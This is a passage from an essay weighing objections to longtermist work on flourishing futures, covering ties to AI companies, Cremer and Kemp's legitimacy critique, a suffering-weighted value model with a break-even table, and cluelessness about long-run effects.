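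Some people in the movement do want to stop AI development, such as Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium, and Dickens, who wants a pause as soon as possible. The objection that effective altruism is too tied to AI companies to stop it is therefore too sweeping for the movement as a whole. It is a more serious worry for organisations that advise AI companies and take donations from their staff, as Forethought does.

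The critics have ties of their own. Both critiques appeared in AI Frontiers, which the Center for AI Safety publishes, so they are not fully independent of each other. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the centre also led a public statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, which was released the day before the listing and now has more than 1,000 signatories. Hendrycks has also held a post at xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. TIME reported that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest. Flourishing-focused groups could take a similar precaution by publishing a limit on income from AI company staff, which would reassure outsiders more than Forethought's practice of monitoring it.

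### Who decides what a good future is

Even people with no financial interest might have no right to choose humanity's future. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) described effective altruism as concentrating decisions among a small set of technocrats. Its opening example was Carrick Flynn, a former member of the Future of Humanity Institute who ran for Congress in Oregon with $11 million from a political committee set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Voters could reject Flynn, but they have no vote on a foundation's grants.

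Cremer and Kemp (2024) gave the most developed form of this objection in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that a "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates the study of existential risk. It combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that moving beyond present human nature has value). They pointed out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which humanity lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, and they doubted that many people would call this a catastrophe.

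Cremer and Kemp supported this with survey figures. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association drew 760 responses, 90% of them from men. Neither survey measured what the public wants from the far future, and Cremer and Kemp called for much more work on that question. They conceded that an unrepresentative view might be correct, but argued that relying on a single such view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

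Cremer and Kemp observed that most people can agree that extinction is bad, but that agreement on which futures are worth protecting is much harder to find. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of what kind of society is best. They wrote mainly about Bostrom and Ord, before Forethought's essays on better futures appeared, but their objection applies with more force to flourishing work. MacAskill and Trammell's formula multiplies survival by flourishing, and nobody can put a number on flourishing without choosing a theory of value.

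They were also sceptical of formal methods for dealing with moral uncertainty, because these tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh other theories when the future population is large. MacAskill and Moorhouse's preferred methods do give more influence to views on which value grows in proportion to resources. A researcher who is sincerely uncertain between moral theories can therefore still reach a total utilitarian's conclusions.

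Cremer and Kemp also worried that fear of catastrophe helps leaders gain power. After the United States built nuclear weapons, it gave the President alone the authority to launch them. They cited a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. People who argue that a few years of AI progress could determine the whole future may give governments a similar justification for taking more power.

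#### The reply from viatopia and shared power

MacAskill's proposals address part of this objection. Viatopia is meant to preserve many moral views, and he wants several countries to share control of superintelligence under agreements that expire. Both would make it harder for any small group, including longtermists, to impose its idea of a good future. Cremer and Kemp's warning about emergency powers is a reason to support both proposals.

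The proposals are less convincing on who sets the agenda. Two wealthy donors paid for Forethought's first years, and the ranking of priorities that MacAskill cited came from 16 people at one summit. Cremer and Kemp raised a similar problem when they asked who "we" are in Ord's plan to make humanity safe first and then reflect on its goals. Before the reflection begins, someone has to decide which risks count and who takes part.

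Moorhouse partly conceded the point in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He worried that Forethought's staff share assumptions that outsiders find hard to identify, and that these might therefore influence research without enough scrutiny. He thought the most useful critics were people close enough to know the context but far enough away to see alternatives. He also valued experts who say that a claim about their own field is confused. Such criticism would improve the research, but it would come from a few well-placed experts rather than the public, and Cremer and Kemp also wanted surveys and public deliberation.

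Public deliberation also has limits. A national vote today leaves out future people and everyone in other countries. Most members of past slave societies would probably have approved of grave wrongs. So the legitimacy objection is stronger as an argument against settling these questions permanently without wide consent than as a claim that the majority is right about them.

### Preventing the worst futures first

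People who give special weight to suffering object that a future can be terrible as well as disappointing, and that preventing terrible futures should come first. The better futures essays leave out such outcomes.

A simple model illustrates the dispute. Suppose a share q of all resources produces suffering, the rest produces good things at a fraction g of the best possible rate, and suffering counts w times as much as comparable happiness. The value of the future is then

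V = g(1 − q) − wq

It falls to zero when q = g/(g + w). The table gives this break-even share.

| Weight on suffering (w) | If the rest is as good as possible (g = 1) | If the rest is a tenth as good (g = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |

MacAskill tentatively gives suffering between 4 and 10 times the weight of good things. He also expects the future to achieve only about a tenth of its potential value. If this is because the good things produced are only about a tenth as good as they could be, then spending between 1% and 2.4% of resources on producing suffering would make the future no better than extinction. Pessimism about reaching a near-best future therefore strengthens the suffering-focused objection.

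Even if suffering is given extra weight, reducing it may not add the most value. Suppose suffering has a weight of 10, 1% of resources produce suffering, and the rest are used a tenth as well as possible. Ending the suffering would add 0.1 to the future's value, while making the rest as good as possible would add about 0.9. With a weight of 100, ending the suffering would add 1, which is slightly more than improving the rest. Much also depends on how common suffering will be, and factory farming is a discouraging precedent.

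Some people think that no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme suffering, which makes calculations about missed opportunities irrelevant to them. One commenter on Hutchinson's post wondered whether extinction would at least end suffering quickly, whereas people might otherwise have to endure a dictatorship, or a superior intelligence that treated them as humans have treated animals. But human extinction might not end suffering, since AI systems, another species or aliens could take our place and treat sentient beings worse.

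In practice, both camps can support protections for digital minds and ways to prevent threats, and MacAskill included risks of astronomical suffering in his proposed list of causes. They are more likely to disagree about settling space. Someone who expects settlers to take suffering with them may want to prevent settlement altogether, while MacAskill wants people to decide how to divide what they find before they settle.

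### Not knowing whether the effects are good

All these arguments assume that people can tell which actions make the distant future better. The objection from cluelessness is that nobody knows whether the effects of our actions, which may be permanent and enormous, are good or bad. This differs from the worry about washing out, which is that the effects fade over time.

Sometimes this ignorance is harmless. Delaying a stranger by a minute could change which children are born and eventually lead to a tyrant, but it could just as easily prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out. Ignorance is more troubling when there are serious reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. For example, a treaty on space resources might prevent a land grab, or it might stop wiser people from writing a better treaty.

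Suppose the treaty would raise or lower the future's value by an amount D, and the evidence supports any probability of a good result from 40% to 60%. The treaty's expected value then lies anywhere between −0.2D and +0.2D. A larger D widens this range in both directions, so higher stakes do not settle whether to support the treaty. Only evidence that moved the whole probability range above or below 50% would do so.

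Cremer and Kemp offer reasons to expect this kind of ignorance. Economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead, and demographers forecast population unreliably even though they know the essential variables. Cremer and Kemp conclude that expected value is not a suitable practical guide to our influence on the long-term future.

The objection applies to survival work as well, so a critic who raises it against Forethought cannot simply favor preventing extinction instead. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, thought it "incredibly uncertain" whether reducing extinction risk does good on balance. He said reducing existential risk is almost certain to be good, but only by definition. In his view, arguments like Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* come nowhere near solving cluelessness.

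MacAskill does not think cluelessness is serious enough to change his priorities. Another commenter, Arepo, argued that the long-run costs of lesser catastrophes follow some predictable patterns, and that being unable to measure these costs precisely is no reason to treat them as negligible. This is a fair reply to someone who ignores such costs, but it is less useful for judging a reform that could plausibly do either good or harm.

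Moorhouse replies more modestly that he is not confident our actions can have effects for millions of years, but thinks this is plausible enough to influence priorities when someone can explain how a decision would have systematic long-run effects. Rules against secretly loyal military AI meet this standard fairly well, because the route from a coup to lasting dictatorship is clear, while a clause about galaxies meets it less well.

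Someone who is clueless about the far future can still work to prevent coups or protect digital minds, because both could matter within our lifetimes. But they would then have to rank projects by their effects over the next few decades, which would put work on dividing distant galaxies at the bottom.
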